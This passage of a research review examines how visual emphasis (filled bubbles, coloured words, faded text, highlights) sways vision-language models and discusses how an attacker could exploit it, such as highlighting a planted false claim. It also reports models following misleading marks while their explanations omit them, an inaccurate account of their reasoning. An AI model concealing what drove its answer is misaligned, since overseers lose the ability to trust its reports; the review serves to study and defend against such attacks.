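A task with no right answer is a purer test of saliency because nothing in the question competes with the visual difference. For the same reason, it is weaker evidence of harm. Choosing the blurred rose isn't a mistake, and a visual difference strong enough to decide between equal options may be far too weak to change an answer the model would otherwise get right.

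A simple calculation shows how large this gap can be. Suppose a model gives each option a score sₖ and chooses option k with probability

P(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and suppose that a mark adds 2 to the score of option b. If all four options start with equal scores, the probability of b jumps from 25% to 71%. If the right answer starts 5 ahead of the others, the same mark raises the probability of b from 0.7% to 4.7%. In RandomBench, this mark would look like a near-takeover of the model's choices, while on an exam question that the model knows, it would rarely change the answer. These numbers are invented, and a real mark might push harder on some questions than on others.

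If this reasoning is right, marks should cause errors mainly on questions that are hard for the model. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern with unmarked options, in which models chose letters in roughly the right proportions on easy questions, but some strongly favored particular letters or positions on hard ones. An attacker would therefore gain most from marking options in questions where the model is uncertain.

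### Marks interact with option position

Lim and Lee found that marking C or D generally shifted answers more than marking A or B. Gemini chose a marked A or B about half the time, and a marked C or D about 70% of the time. Subtracting the shifts from these rates suggests that Gemini also chose C and D somewhat more often when nothing was marked, but that gap seems to have been much smaller, so an existing preference apparently doesn't explain the whole difference.

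The cause could be the letter, its position on the page or both. In RandomBench, most models still favoured C when all four options were blank, so letters alone may matter. Position also matters without letters. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model pick the best image for each of 300 prompts, and replaced the letters with two-character codes that gave no hint of order. Qwen still picked the first image in 51.8% of its calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if it chose each position equally often.

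That is a preference for the first option, while Lim and Lee found stronger effects for the last two, so there is no general rule about which position is most vulnerable. A model's preference can also depend on both the letter and its position. In the 2025 work on selection bias, one model favoured C on hard questions when the options ran from A to D, but favoured D when the order was reversed and D came first.

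In *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions, shuffling the options changed the models' accuracy by only 0.33% and left their ranking the same. This is weak evidence against a position preference, because accuracy can hide one. A model that favours option C gains points when C is right and loses them when it isn't, and the gains and losses can nearly cancel out if the right answers are spread evenly across the options. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether an attacker can push a particular question towards a particular answer.

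Marking every option in turn, as Lim and Lee did, shows that the effect of a mark varies by position, but not whether the option's letter or its place causes the variation. One fix is to rotate the four answers through all four positions and, for each order, make one unmarked image and four with a different option marked in each, for a total of 20 images per question. Repeating the test with neutral codes in place of letters would then show how much of the variation is due to the letters.

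### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated Lim and Lee's experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) still cites it as evidence that VLMs favour marked options, although all four models Lim and Lee tested are from 2024 or earlier.

A repeat would be easier to interpret today, because some newer models lose little accuracy when a question is shown as an image. In *VISTA-Bench*, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.1% on MMLU as text and stayed within about two points of that on images with different font sizes. The choice of font made more difference to Qwen3-VL-32B, which fell from 82.9% on text to 78.6% on images in Arial and 72.3% in a brush script. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports differences of up to 47 points between fonts, with handwriting lowering scores the most. A repeat would therefore need to use the same font for marked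 and unmarked images, and to use the score on unmarked images as its baseline, not the score on typed text.

The closest test of newer models is Distract-Bench. Sun, Zhan and colleagues built it for *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) by adding true but irrelevant details to 506 images from mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks. In one example, they added a red circle and a label to a wrong option. The benchmark tests whether a model can ignore something prominent that has no bearing on the answer, but it doesn't measure emphasis alone because it also adds content.

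GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 69.2% and GPT-5's from 81.6% to 78.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2. The newer model lost less accuracy in both families, which is consistent with susceptibility having declined since 2024. Some of each drop could come from the image generator that produced most of the edited pictures, since the unedited ones hadn't been through it.

Reasoning at length before answering didn't help. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 4.0 points, and five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost between 8.1 and 12.8, all more than the models they were based on. Sun and colleagues found that the wrong answers often cited the added detail as evidence. No one has yet tested whether extended reasoning would help a model ignore a filled bubble or a larger font.

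## Colour and contrast in text that a model reads from an image

Most documents, such as product reviews and reference letters, have no answer options to mark. Emphasis falls on single words, and the model has to reach a judgement from the whole text. Ide and colleagues tested the effect of recolouring a few of those words or fading everything around them.

### One sentence in 37 versions

They built 100 short sentences, like "The new system is excellent but has terrible design", from neutral templates and a fixed list of positive and negative words. They drew each sentence in black on a white 800 by 600 pixel canvas and asked a VLM to label it positive, neutral or negative. Then they recoloured either the positive or the negative words and kept everything else the same, including the line breaks. They used six hues at three strengths for each group of words, so each sentence had 36 coloured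 versions as well as the black one.

The colours in the experiment are dark. Each of a pixel's red, green and blue channels runs from 0 to 255, and black text has all three at 0. The strongest red raises the red channel to 136, and the weakest raises it only to 34, which is close to black. A coloured word therefore contrasts slightly less with the white page than the black words around it, and only its hue makes it stand out. Ide and colleagues did not match the hues for visibility, so comparing green with blue also compares a lighter colour with a darker one.

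To measure the effect, they turned each label into a number m, with +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. The bias score for a colour condition c is the average over the N sentences in that condition, minus the average for the same sentences in black:

B_c = (1/N) Σᵢ m(ŷᵢ,c) − (1/N) Σᵢ m(ŷᵢ,black)

Suppose a model labels 40 of the black sentences positive, 20 neutral and 40 negative, for an average of 0. With the positive words in green, it labels 61 positive, 20 neutral and 19 negative. The average is now (61 − 19)/100, so B_c is +0.42. Here 21 sentences moved two steps, from negative to positive, but 42 sentences moving one step each would give the same score. A B_c of 0.42 therefore means that at least 21 of the 100 labels changed.

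The table gives the most extreme scores for each model over all 36 colour conditions.

| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Qwen2-VL moved furthest towards positive when the positive words were green or blue, and furthest towards negative when the negative words were red. Picking the largest of 36 results exaggerates the effect, and the scores have no error bars. The LLaVA scores could reflect only a handful of borderline sentences changing label. The Qwen2-VL scores are far too large for that explanation, and in both Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2 stronger colours tended to produce larger shifts, which would not happen by chance.

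### Green words, or good words that stand out?

These results fit two explanations. Colour may make the model draw more on the coloured words, in which case colouring positive words should push the label towards positive and colouring negative words should push it towards negative, whatever the hue. Or the model may have learned that green means good and red means bad, in which case green should push the label towards positive and red towards negative, whichever words they are on.

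Qwen2-VL's two extreme results can't distinguish between these explanations, because green was on positive words and red on negative ones. Red on "excellent" and green on "terrible" would be more informative. Both are among the 36 conditions, but Ide and colleagues don't discuss that comparison. They group blue with green as the colours that made Qwen2-VL most positive. Blue has a weaker link with approval than green, so this slightly favours the first explanation.

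A sentence that praises a system and condemns its design also has no clearly right label. B_c counts labels that moved, whether or not they were correct, so it isn't a following rate. As with the near-identical roses in RandomBench, a small push can decide between labels that are almost tied. The experiment is good evidence that colour can tip Qwen2-VL's verdict on a mixed review. It is weak evidence that green ink could rescue a plainly bad one. (Ide and colleagues suggest normalising the styling before a model reads the text, though in some documents the colour carries information.)

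### Sorting the words into halves

A second set contained 100 longer texts, each with all its positive words in one half and all its negative words in the other. Ide and colleagues applied the same 37 conditions and also recorded whether each model's label matched the first or second half of the text. In the table, the colour range is the difference between a model's largest positive and largest negative shift.

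| Model | Colour range, short | Colour range, long | Half the model followed | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.00 | Second | 100% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.00 | Second | 100% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.12 | 0.16 | First | 97% |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | First | 93% |

They conclude that position becomes the main influence in longer texts and colour a secondary one. Qwen2-VL, which had the largest colour effect on short sentences, had none here and always gave the label that matched the second half. The LLaVA models had shown little colour effect even on short sentences.

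IDEFICS2 is an exception, because both colour and position affect its labels. Its range grew from 0.52 to 0.78, so at least 39 of the 100 texts changed label between the two most extreme colour conditions. If it had followed the first half on 93% of the texts in every condition, the range could not have exceeded 0.28. The 93% must therefore be an average or apply only to some conditions, and IDEFICS2 must have followed the first half much less often in at least one colour condition.

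The long texts differ from the short sentences in both length and word grouping, so it isn't clear which change removed the colour effect in Qwen2-VL. The writer of a long report that mixes praise and criticism throughout might still gain from colouring the praise. If the report has a section on strengths followed by one on weaknesses, a model like Qwen2-VL might respond only to the order of the sections.

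### Hue in CLIP's encoding

To find out where the colour effect might come from, Ide and colleagues looked at how CLIP encodes coloured words. They took the vectors that CLIP's text network gives for "good" and "bad" and used the difference between them as an axis. They then drew a single word, swept its colour around the colour wheel, and calculated how far the image vector v lay along the axis:

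position = v · (t_good − t_bad) / ‖t_good − t_bad‖

They varied the hue of six words (warm, cold, safe, dangerous, good and bad) and measured the movement along ten axes. On the good–bad axis, several words moved together, sitting higher near green and lower near blue. The pattern was similarly clear on the sad–happy axis, but the movement was smaller on the safety and temperature axes. Since the word stayed the same while the hue changed, the hue must have caused the movement.

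This result about CLIP doesn't explain the labels that the VLMs gave. Words sit lowest on the good–bad axis when they are blue, yet colouring positive words blue helped to make Qwen2-VL more positive. The LLaVA models don't fit the explanation either. Their vision encoder comes from CLIP, so a hue effect in CLIP's encoding should appear in them most directly, but they barely reacted to colour. Perhaps hue does shift their image vectors, but the shift has little effect on the language model's output.

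Ide and colleagues call the probe a diagnostic and don't claim that it shows the mechanism in every model. A stronger test would change the encoding but not the picture. An experimenter could take Qwen2-VL's vectors for a green "excellent", remove their shift along the good–bad direction, and check whether the label returned to its value for black text.

### A black word in fading text

An advantage of the contrast experiment is that its questions have right answers. Ide and colleagues took 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases from short passages, and rendered each question as an image with up to 600 characters of its passage. They kept one wrong word, the decoy, in black and set the rest of the text in one of six greys, from level 1 (almost black) to level 240 (almost white). The decoy was the word in the passage that CLIP rated most similar in meaning to the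 right answer, which made it a plausible mistake.

The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the decoy.

| Grey level of the other text | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-Mistral-7B | IDEFICS2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19 | 27 | 24 |
| 16 | 4 | 19 | 25 | 23 |
| 64 | 4 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| 128 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
| 192 | 5 | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| 240 | 6 | 25 | 27 | 36 |

The first row is close to a baseline without emphasis, because at level 1 the other text is nearly black too and the decoy doesn't stand out. The decoy's share in the last row, a quarter to a third of the answers in three of the models, therefore overstates the effect of emphasis. From level 1 to level 240, the share rises by 12 points for IDEFICS2, 6 for LLaVA-Vicuna, 2 for Qwen2-VL and 0 for LLaVA-Mistral. One point is one question, and LLaVA-Mistral's share varied by 3 points without any trend,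 so a rise of 2 means very little.

Most of the rise also came at levels 192 and 240, where the rest of the text is becoming hard to see. At level 64 no model had moved by more than a point from its baseline. At level 128, a middle grey in which a black word is easy to spot, IDEFICS2 was up by 3 points and the others by at most 1. Level 240 on white has a contrast ratio of about 1.1 to 1 by the formula web designers use, while the minimum for ordinary text in accessibility guidelines is 4.5 to 1. A model that can no longer read the passage may have only the black word to base its answer on. This explanation fits the results better than the decoy pulling the model away from evidence it can still read, though an effect of emphasis that needs very strong contrast would produce the same pattern.

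Results for three of the models also call for caution because their answers hardly ever matched the right ones, leaving very few right answers for a decoy to change. Ide and colleagues scored answers with F1, which measures how well the words in an answer match those in the right answer, from 0 to 1. Averaged over the six greys with no word singled out, Qwen2-VL scored 0.745 and the other three between 0.05 and 0.06. Long answers could partly explain the low scores, since a model that copies out much of the passage gets a low F1 and will often include the decoy whatever its colour.

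Qwen2-VL is the only one of the four models that could do the task, and the decoy barely lowered its F1, from 0.745 to 0.738. When the right answer was in black instead of the decoy, F1 rose to 0.828, probably in part because the answer stayed readable while everything else faded.

A cleaner test would keep the whole passage readable and make the decoy stand out in some other way, such as a yellow background.

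### Highlighting one of two conflicting sources

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* includes a test of nearly this kind, though it mainly examines how 13 VLMs respond when a passage contradicts the answer they would otherwise give. To establish that answer, the researchers asked each model every question five times without a passage and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way every time.

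For the styling test they gave the model two passages on the same question, one as typed text and the other as an image of text. The passages came from NQ-SWAP, a dataset that replaces the answer in a real passage with another name or term. Each passage supported a different wrong answer, while the model's own knowledge supported the right one. The measure is the image-over-text gap:

G = 100 × (EFR_I − EFR_T) / (EFR_I + EFR_T)

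EFR_I is the share of questions on which the model gives the image's answer in all three of its attempts, and EFR_T is the same for the typed passage. G is 100 if the model only follows the image and −100 if it only follows the text. Because G divides the difference between the two shares by their sum, a moderate difference can look large. On ConflictQA, a second dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a G of 85 when the image came second. This corresponds to following the image on about 30% of questions and the text on about 2.5%. On the rest, the model followed neither consistently.

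Compared with the default black-on-white text, red text or a yellow background changed G only slightly when applied to the whole passage, and much more when applied only to the answer given in the image. This held for both models tested, regardless of which source came first. The effect sizes appear only in charts, without exact values, and results from two models don't establish how the other eleven would react.

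This result is better evidence that emphasis affects answers than the coloured sentiment words are. Red may suggest that something is bad, but it gives little indication of whether a particular name or date is correct. Highlighting also leaves the rest of the passage readable. However, the study didn't test a highlight on some other phrase in the same passage. Nothing stands out in a passage printed in a single colour, so the comparison can't rule out that a coloured phrase anywhere in the image would make the model favour that source.

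*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* treats highlighting the answer as an upper bound, because it requires knowing the answer. An attacker who plants a false claim in a document already knows which answer to highlight. Planting the claim adds content, while highlighting it changes only its emphasis and makes the model more likely to choose it over a competing source.

### What else changes which source wins

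A model's answer can depend on whether the passage is presented as an image or as text, as well as on colour. In tests with a single passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the passage's answer instead of its own prior answer more often when the passage was an image, by 32 percentage points on ConflictQA and 20 on NQ-SWAP. For GPT-5.4, the increases were 11 and 2.5 points. The smaller LLaVA model followed the passage less often when it was an image, by 16 and 29 points.

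The order of the text and image also affects which one a model favours. On ConflictQA, InternVL3-38B had a G of −21 when the image came first and +85 when it came second. Eight of the 13 models switched which source they favoured when the order changed on ConflictQA, and six did so on NQ-SWAP. Many of them tended to follow whichever source came last, much as Qwen2-VL followed the second half of the long texts.

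Poor reading doesn't explain these differences. The researchers had three of the open-weight models copy out the text in the default images, and the copies matched the originals almost perfectly. One of the three was from the LLaVA-v1.6 family, which hardly ever answered a SQuAD question correctly in the contrast experiment. Different prompts and longer passages may account for some of that gap, but the accurate copying is another sign that low scores in that experiment don't necessarily mean the text was illegible.

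The effect of highlighting also depends on how the software cuts up the image. When the researchers prepared Qwen2.5-VL's images as a set of 336-pixel-square views, as LLaVA does, its G for single passages on NQ-SWAP went from 10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. Preparing LLaVA's images in the Qwen style changed its G by only 4 points. Two products built on the same model might therefore respond differently to the same highlighted file if they resize images differently.

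### Newer models

The four models tested with coloured sentiment words and fading text are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024. No one seems to have published the same tests on a large commercial model. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but for those models it establishes only the effects of using an image at all and of order.

The closest test on other recent models colours all of the text. *Same Content, Different Answers* rendered 1,085 MMLU questions in black and again in one of six colours, and gave them to 15 models. The table shows accuracy on questions that the model transcribed perfectly.

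| Model | Black | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow | Magenta | Cyan | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 80.4 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 79.8 | 86.8 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 84.8 |

The researchers point out that every model did better in at least one colour than in black, and that most did better in red or yellow. But each colour was tested on a different set of about 180 questions. With so few, chance can easily move a score by two or three points, and the best of six scores will usually beat the overall average. Both models did worst on the blue questions, which may simply have been harder. Averaged over the colours, GPT-5-mini lost 1.5 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2. That weakens the earlier worry that colouring one answer option might help by making it easier to read.

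It also agrees with the small effect of colouring a whole passage red. Neither result predicts how a single coloured word would affect these models, because in both cases nothing stands out from the surrounding text.

Recent models can detect colour. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) asked models to name the colour of text in an image. Gemini-3-Flash was right every time over eight colours, and most of the others were right on more than 97% of samples, but GLM-4.5V got only 19% to 40% right, depending on the colour. Bold and italic were much harder. The best model identified the font style in only 33.6% of cases, and the test's error breakdown shows 70.5% of bold samples labelled as regular. An attacker might therefore get more from colour than from bold type, although a model that labels bold text as regular could still give it extra weight.

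## Whether a model's explanation mentions the mark it followed

Most recent models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a VLM writes "option C is marked, so the answer is C", readers can see that it followed the mark. But when Qwen2.5-VL-7B called a purple polygon red, its chain of thought didn't mention the marks indicating that "red" was correct. How often a model leaves out the mark it followed depends on the model and the kind of cue.

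### Planting a bias in two directions

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used 100 questions about depth. Each shows a photograph with a red box around one object and a blue box around another, and asks which object is closer to the camera. They made two versions of every question, one in which a planted bias points to the right answer and one in which it points to the wrong answer. They planted three kinds of bias in the image:

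- a written hint laid over the photograph
- a thicker line around one of the two boxes
- a swap of the objects' left and right positions

Three other edits, roughly parallel to these, were in the text: a hint in the question, asterisks around an option's letter, and a swap in the order of the options. Of the image edits, only the thicker box changes emphasis. The overlaid hint adds words, as a typographic attack does, and the image swap rearranges the scene.

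The measure is the accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy when the bias helps − accuracy when it misleads

The bias is present in both the helpful and the misleading version, so if a thicker line only disturbed the model, accuracy would tend to fall in both and the gap between them would stay near zero. The gap doesn't measure how often the model follows the bias, because it also includes the accuracy gained when the bias points to the right answer. If accuracy is 80% with no bias, 86% with a helpful one and 74% with a misleading one, the gap is 12 points, but the misleading bias lowered accuracy by only 6.

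Balasubramanian and colleagues analysed explanations only where the gap was statistically significant. If a model gets a pairs right only when the bias helps, and b pairs right only when it misleads, the test statistic is

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

and it has to exceed about 3.84. With a = 15 and b = 5 it is 5, which passes. With a = 10 and b = 3 it is 3.8, which just fails, although the gap is 7 points. With 100 questions, then, a weak effect of box thickness could drop out before anyone looked at the explanations.

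Some pairs had a model answer correctly when the bias pointed to the right answer and incorrectly when it pointed to a wrong one. For these pairs, GPT-4.1 classified each explanation by whether it cited the bias as a reason, mentioned it but discarded it, or left it out.

### Which influences models admit to

Four of the 12 VLMs (QVQ-72B, o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. These four had smaller accuracy gaps and mentioned the planted biases much more often. The other eight almost never mentioned them, even when their accuracy gaps were large.

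Even the four reasoning models cited biases in images less often than biases in text. They cited written hints most often, and box thickness and left–right position hardly at all. Balasubramanian and colleagues give these rates only in charts, so the ranking is clearer than the exact rates. The researchers also saw only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning into its answer, so they may have missed some mentions. The models cited a bias more often when it misled them than when it helped them, which is more encouraging for anyone trying to catch an attack.

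Another warning sign was that the model sometimes argued for the right answer in its explanation and then abruptly chose the other one. In one case, it described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader could spot this contradiction without knowing about the bias, but it was less common when the bias was in the image.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models cite an influence when relying on it seems reasonable. Two further tests, with no planted marks, illustrate this. In Waterbirds, models classify a bird as a water bird or a land bird against a background that may not match. In CelebA, they classify celebrities as blond or not blond, and blond hair is more common among the women. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

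| Model | Bird: background helps | Background misleads | Cites background | Hair: gender helps | Gender misleads | Cites gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 | 64 | 76 | 91 | 88 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97 | 49 | 41 | 94 | 88 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 96 | 85 | 87 | 93 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 90 | 70 | 92 | 87 | 0 |

Across all 12 models, the rate was between 41% and 94% for the background and never exceeded 1% for gender. A lake behind a bird is as visual as a thick box, so it would be too broad to conclude that models' explanations omit visual influences in general. The comparison with gender is less convincing than it looks, because gender may have influenced few of the answers and so left little to mention. The gaps for hair colour ran from −4 to 10 points, compared with 7 to 64 for birds.

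If the suggestion is right, models should mention a tick beside an option more often than a thicker line or a larger font, because a person might sensibly take a tick into account. Edits that only add emphasis would then be the hardest to detect from a model's explanation.

### Fifty polygons and four outcomes

The marks in *Beyond What They Say* are of the tick-like kind, although the main text describes them only as a visual endorsement of one option and doesn't give their shape, colour or size. They count as emphasis edits because they leave the polygon purple and visible, but like the filled bubble they also recommend an answer. No condition made an option stand out without recommending it, so the results measure the combined effect of prominence and recommendation.

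There are four possible outcomes, because a model can follow or resist the mark and its explanation can mention the mark or not. Resisting includes picking a different wrong option. A mention must refer to the mark or hint itself, and it counts even if the model rejects the advice. Another language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators on 112 of 113 checked judgments.

The table shows outcomes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 50 polygon scenes it had answered correctly without any cue. In the second row, the prompt also contained a written hint in favour of the same wrong colour as the mark, and a mention of either cue counts.

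| Misleading cues | Followed, mentioned | Followed, silent | Resisted, mentioned | Resisted, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image mark | 4 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Image mark and text hint | 43 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

With the mark alone, the model followed it on 44 scenes and did not mention it on 40 of them. With the hint added, the model followed the mark on 49 scenes and did not mention it on 6 of them. Measuring only the failures in which the model did not mention the mark would show a large improvement, from 80% to 12% of all scenes, even though the model was wrong more often.

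The reason is that the rate of silent failures is a product:

silent failures = share followed × share of those with no mention

For the mark alone this is 0.88 × 0.91 = 0.80. With both cues it is 0.98 × 0.12 = 0.12. The product can fall because the model resists more or because it admits to more, and here all of the fall came from admitting to more. (The rise from 44 to 49 is less certain. The researchers picked out this comparison after the fact, and when they corrected for all 24 they had made, the interval for the rise included zero.)

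The model's explanations mentioned the text hint far more often than the image mark. In the 49 cases where the model followed a cue, its explanation mentioned only the text hint in 35, only the image mark in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. A reader of those 35 explanations would learn that the prompt suggested an answer, but not that someone had altered the image. The model followed the image mark without mentioning it on 40 scenes before the text hint was added and on 41 afterwards.

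### The same marks on other models

The other three open-weight models behaved quite differently. The next table covers only image marks, again on scenes each model got right without cues. The second task uses photographs in which the researchers changed an object's colour.

| Model | Polygons: followed | Of those, silent | Recoloured photographs: followed | Of those, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
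| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 of 50 | 40 | 19 of 68 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 48 | 2 | 0 of 45 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 of 33 | 4 | 12 of 41 | 12 |
| Gemma3-4B | 15 of 18 | 7 | 8 of 26 | 7 |

InternVL followed the mark on nearly every polygon, and its explanations mentioned the mark in 27 of 31 cases. This is the clearest sign that mentioning a mark doesn't protect a model from following it. On the photographs, InternVL followed the mark less often, but its explanations never mentioned it. So a model that mentions marks on one task may not mention them on another.

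Qwen3.5-9B is the only model that mostly resisted the mark. It mentioned the mark on 32 of the 48 polygons and then answered correctly on 26 of those. It did slightly better when it didn't mention the mark, answering correctly on 14 of 16. The odds ratio is (26/6) ÷ (14/2), or about 0.6, and a ratio below 1 means that mentioning a cue goes with less resistance. With the models pooled, the ratio was below 1 in 11 of 12 conditions. These results don't show that mentioning a cue weakens resistance, because a model that bases its answer on a cue has more reason to mention it, and removing a single model from the pool reversed the direction in half of the conditions.

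Adding a text hint made even Qwen3.5-9B much easier to mislead. It followed the endorsed colour on 24 of 48 polygons, up from 8, and on 8 of 45 photographs, up from none.

That matters for the only results on commercial models, because all of those runs combined a misleading image mark with a misleading text hint. BLINK, the third task, uses two-option questions about art style and visual similarity.

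| Model | Task | Followed | Of those, silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | BLINK | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Photographs | 0 of 48 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | BLINK | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

These runs don't isolate the mark's effect, and if the commercial models resemble Qwen3.5-9B, much of the effect comes from the text. But the runs do show that models from 2026 can still follow a misleading endorsement without mentioning it. GPT-6 Luna did so on 19 of 22 BLINK questions. With two options, every wrong answer counts as following, but a model that guessed again would be wrong only about half the time. The runs used different procedures, and the services didn't fix the exact model version, so the table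 can't be used to rank the three companies' models.

### Asking for the evidence first

*Beyond What They Say* tested a possible remedy, a prompt telling the model to state its visual evidence and report any cues along with its answer. Both cues were present in these tests. On 40 polygon scenes, the new prompt reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures from 6 to 0, but the model followed the cues on 39 scenes with either prompt. On 65 recoloured photographs, it followed the cues on 54 with the ordinary prompt and 62 with the new one. It also mentioned the cues less often with the new prompt, even though that prompt asked it to report them.

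Across 12 combinations of model and task, models followed the mark more often in seven, equally often in two and less often in three. A written warning did not reduce following either. When the prompt attributed the hint to "an earlier annotator" and said it might be wrong, silent failures on 49 polygons fell from 39 to 5, but the number of hints followed stayed at 43.

Research on when models settle on an answer suggests why. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) stopped 18 VLMs at successive points in their reasoning and measured the probability of each answer. The models often favoured their final answer before they had written anything or within the first few steps, and later steps tended to strengthen that preference. Models trained to reason corrected themselves more. If a mark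 has already tipped a model towards "red", asking for evidence may mostly produce evidence for red. Measuring these probabilities on marked and unmarked copies of the same image would show whether the mark acts that early, but nobody has done this.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also tested whether a second model could detect a misleading hint by reading the explanation. The hints were sentences, such as one saying that a Stanford professor had indicated answer B. When a reasoning-trained model wrote the explanation, the second model could often detect the hint if it knew to look for one. It did worse when asked only whether the answer had come from text or from the image, because the long explanations read like real descriptions of the picture. That question would not help detect a saliency attack, since the mark and the true evidence are both in the image.

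Most hints were about as influential and as detectable when printed inside the image as when typed in the prompt. This seems to conflict with Balasubramanian and colleagues' finding that models cite overlaid hints less than typed ones, though the models and measures differ. The first result suggests that a mark may go unmentioned more because it has no words than because it is in the image.

### What silence says about the explanation

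It is tempting to call an explanation false if it omits the mark that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that it might only be incomplete, since a few sentences can't list everything that affected a large network. If so, some of a model's other explanations for the same answer should mention the cue. Their measure is the chance of finding at least one mention among k explanations, given that c of n samples contain one:

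faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 16 samples mention the cue, a single sample has a 12.5% chance of doing so, and four samples have a 45% chance.

They tested small models on text-only questions with several cues. The cue closest to a drawn mark was a black square beside the suggested option and beside the right answers in a few worked examples. When the cue was a hint from a professor, Gemma-3-4B's score reached almost 0.9 at 16 samples. With the black squares, extra samples barely raised any model's score. So the argument from incompleteness holds up fairly well for advice in words but poorly for the cue that most resembles a saliency attack.

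An explanation that never mentions the squares can still affect the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced such explanations with three dots, up to 60% of one model's answers changed. The squares may have influenced the answers by shaping the reasoning.

*Beyond What They Say* also tested which part of an explanation has this effect. The researchers showed 50 recoloured photographs with both misleading cues to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, started its replies with different prepared texts, and had it choose an answer.

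| Start of the reply | Correct, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Its own explanation from the misled run | 3 |
| Its explanation from the run without cues | 30 |
| Only its answer from the run without cues | 38 |
| The explanation from the run without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The answer alone helped more than the full explanation, and the explanation without its answer hardly helped at all. Most of the remaining text described method in general terms, so detailed observations might have helped more. Still, an explanation can change the answer just by naming one, so when swapping explanations changes the answer, we can't assume that the reasoning caused the change.

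In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, though they would keep using it for monitoring. The evidence on marks in images supports at least the claim that it is not sufficient. An explanation that mentions a mark is useful evidence of tampering, but one that doesn't is very weak evidence that the image is clean.

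### Reading the answer from the hidden state

*Beyond What They Say* also uses a technique called Patchscopes to search for traces of the mark inside the model. On 30 polygon scenes per model, with image marks alone, the researchers took the vector the model computed just before its final answer. They copied that vector into a separate text-only run that contained no explanation, and measured how much probability this second run gave to the endorsed wrong option.

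Vectors from marked scenes raised that probability by 38.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8.3 for Qwen3.5-9B and 48.5 for InternVL3.5-8B, compared with vectors from the same scenes without marks. It also rose, from 21% to 47%, on 13 scenes where Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the mark without mentioning it.

At that point the model is about to output a letter, so its vector should contain the letter, and reading the answer probabilities directly from the original runs gave similar shifts (40.2, 8.9 and 59.3 points). The copied vector may therefore carry only "C", without any information about why the model chose it. At earlier layers, where information about the mark might be separate from the choice of answer, the shifts weren't reliably different from zero after correction for multiple tests. For Qwen3.5-9B, copying the vector from a marked scene didn't clearly have a larger effect than copying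 nothing. The test therefore can't show whether a model that didn't mention the mark had detected it and left it out, or had never represented it as a mark.

A simpler experiment would get closer to an answer by asking the model, after it has replied, whether any option in the image was marked. Asking the same question about unmarked copies would show how often it says yes when there is no mark. If the model can identify the mark when asked but left it out of its explanation, better prompting or training might fix the omission. A model that can't identify the mark won't report it even when asked to be honest.

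## Boxes, brightness and staging in images that a model scores or chooses

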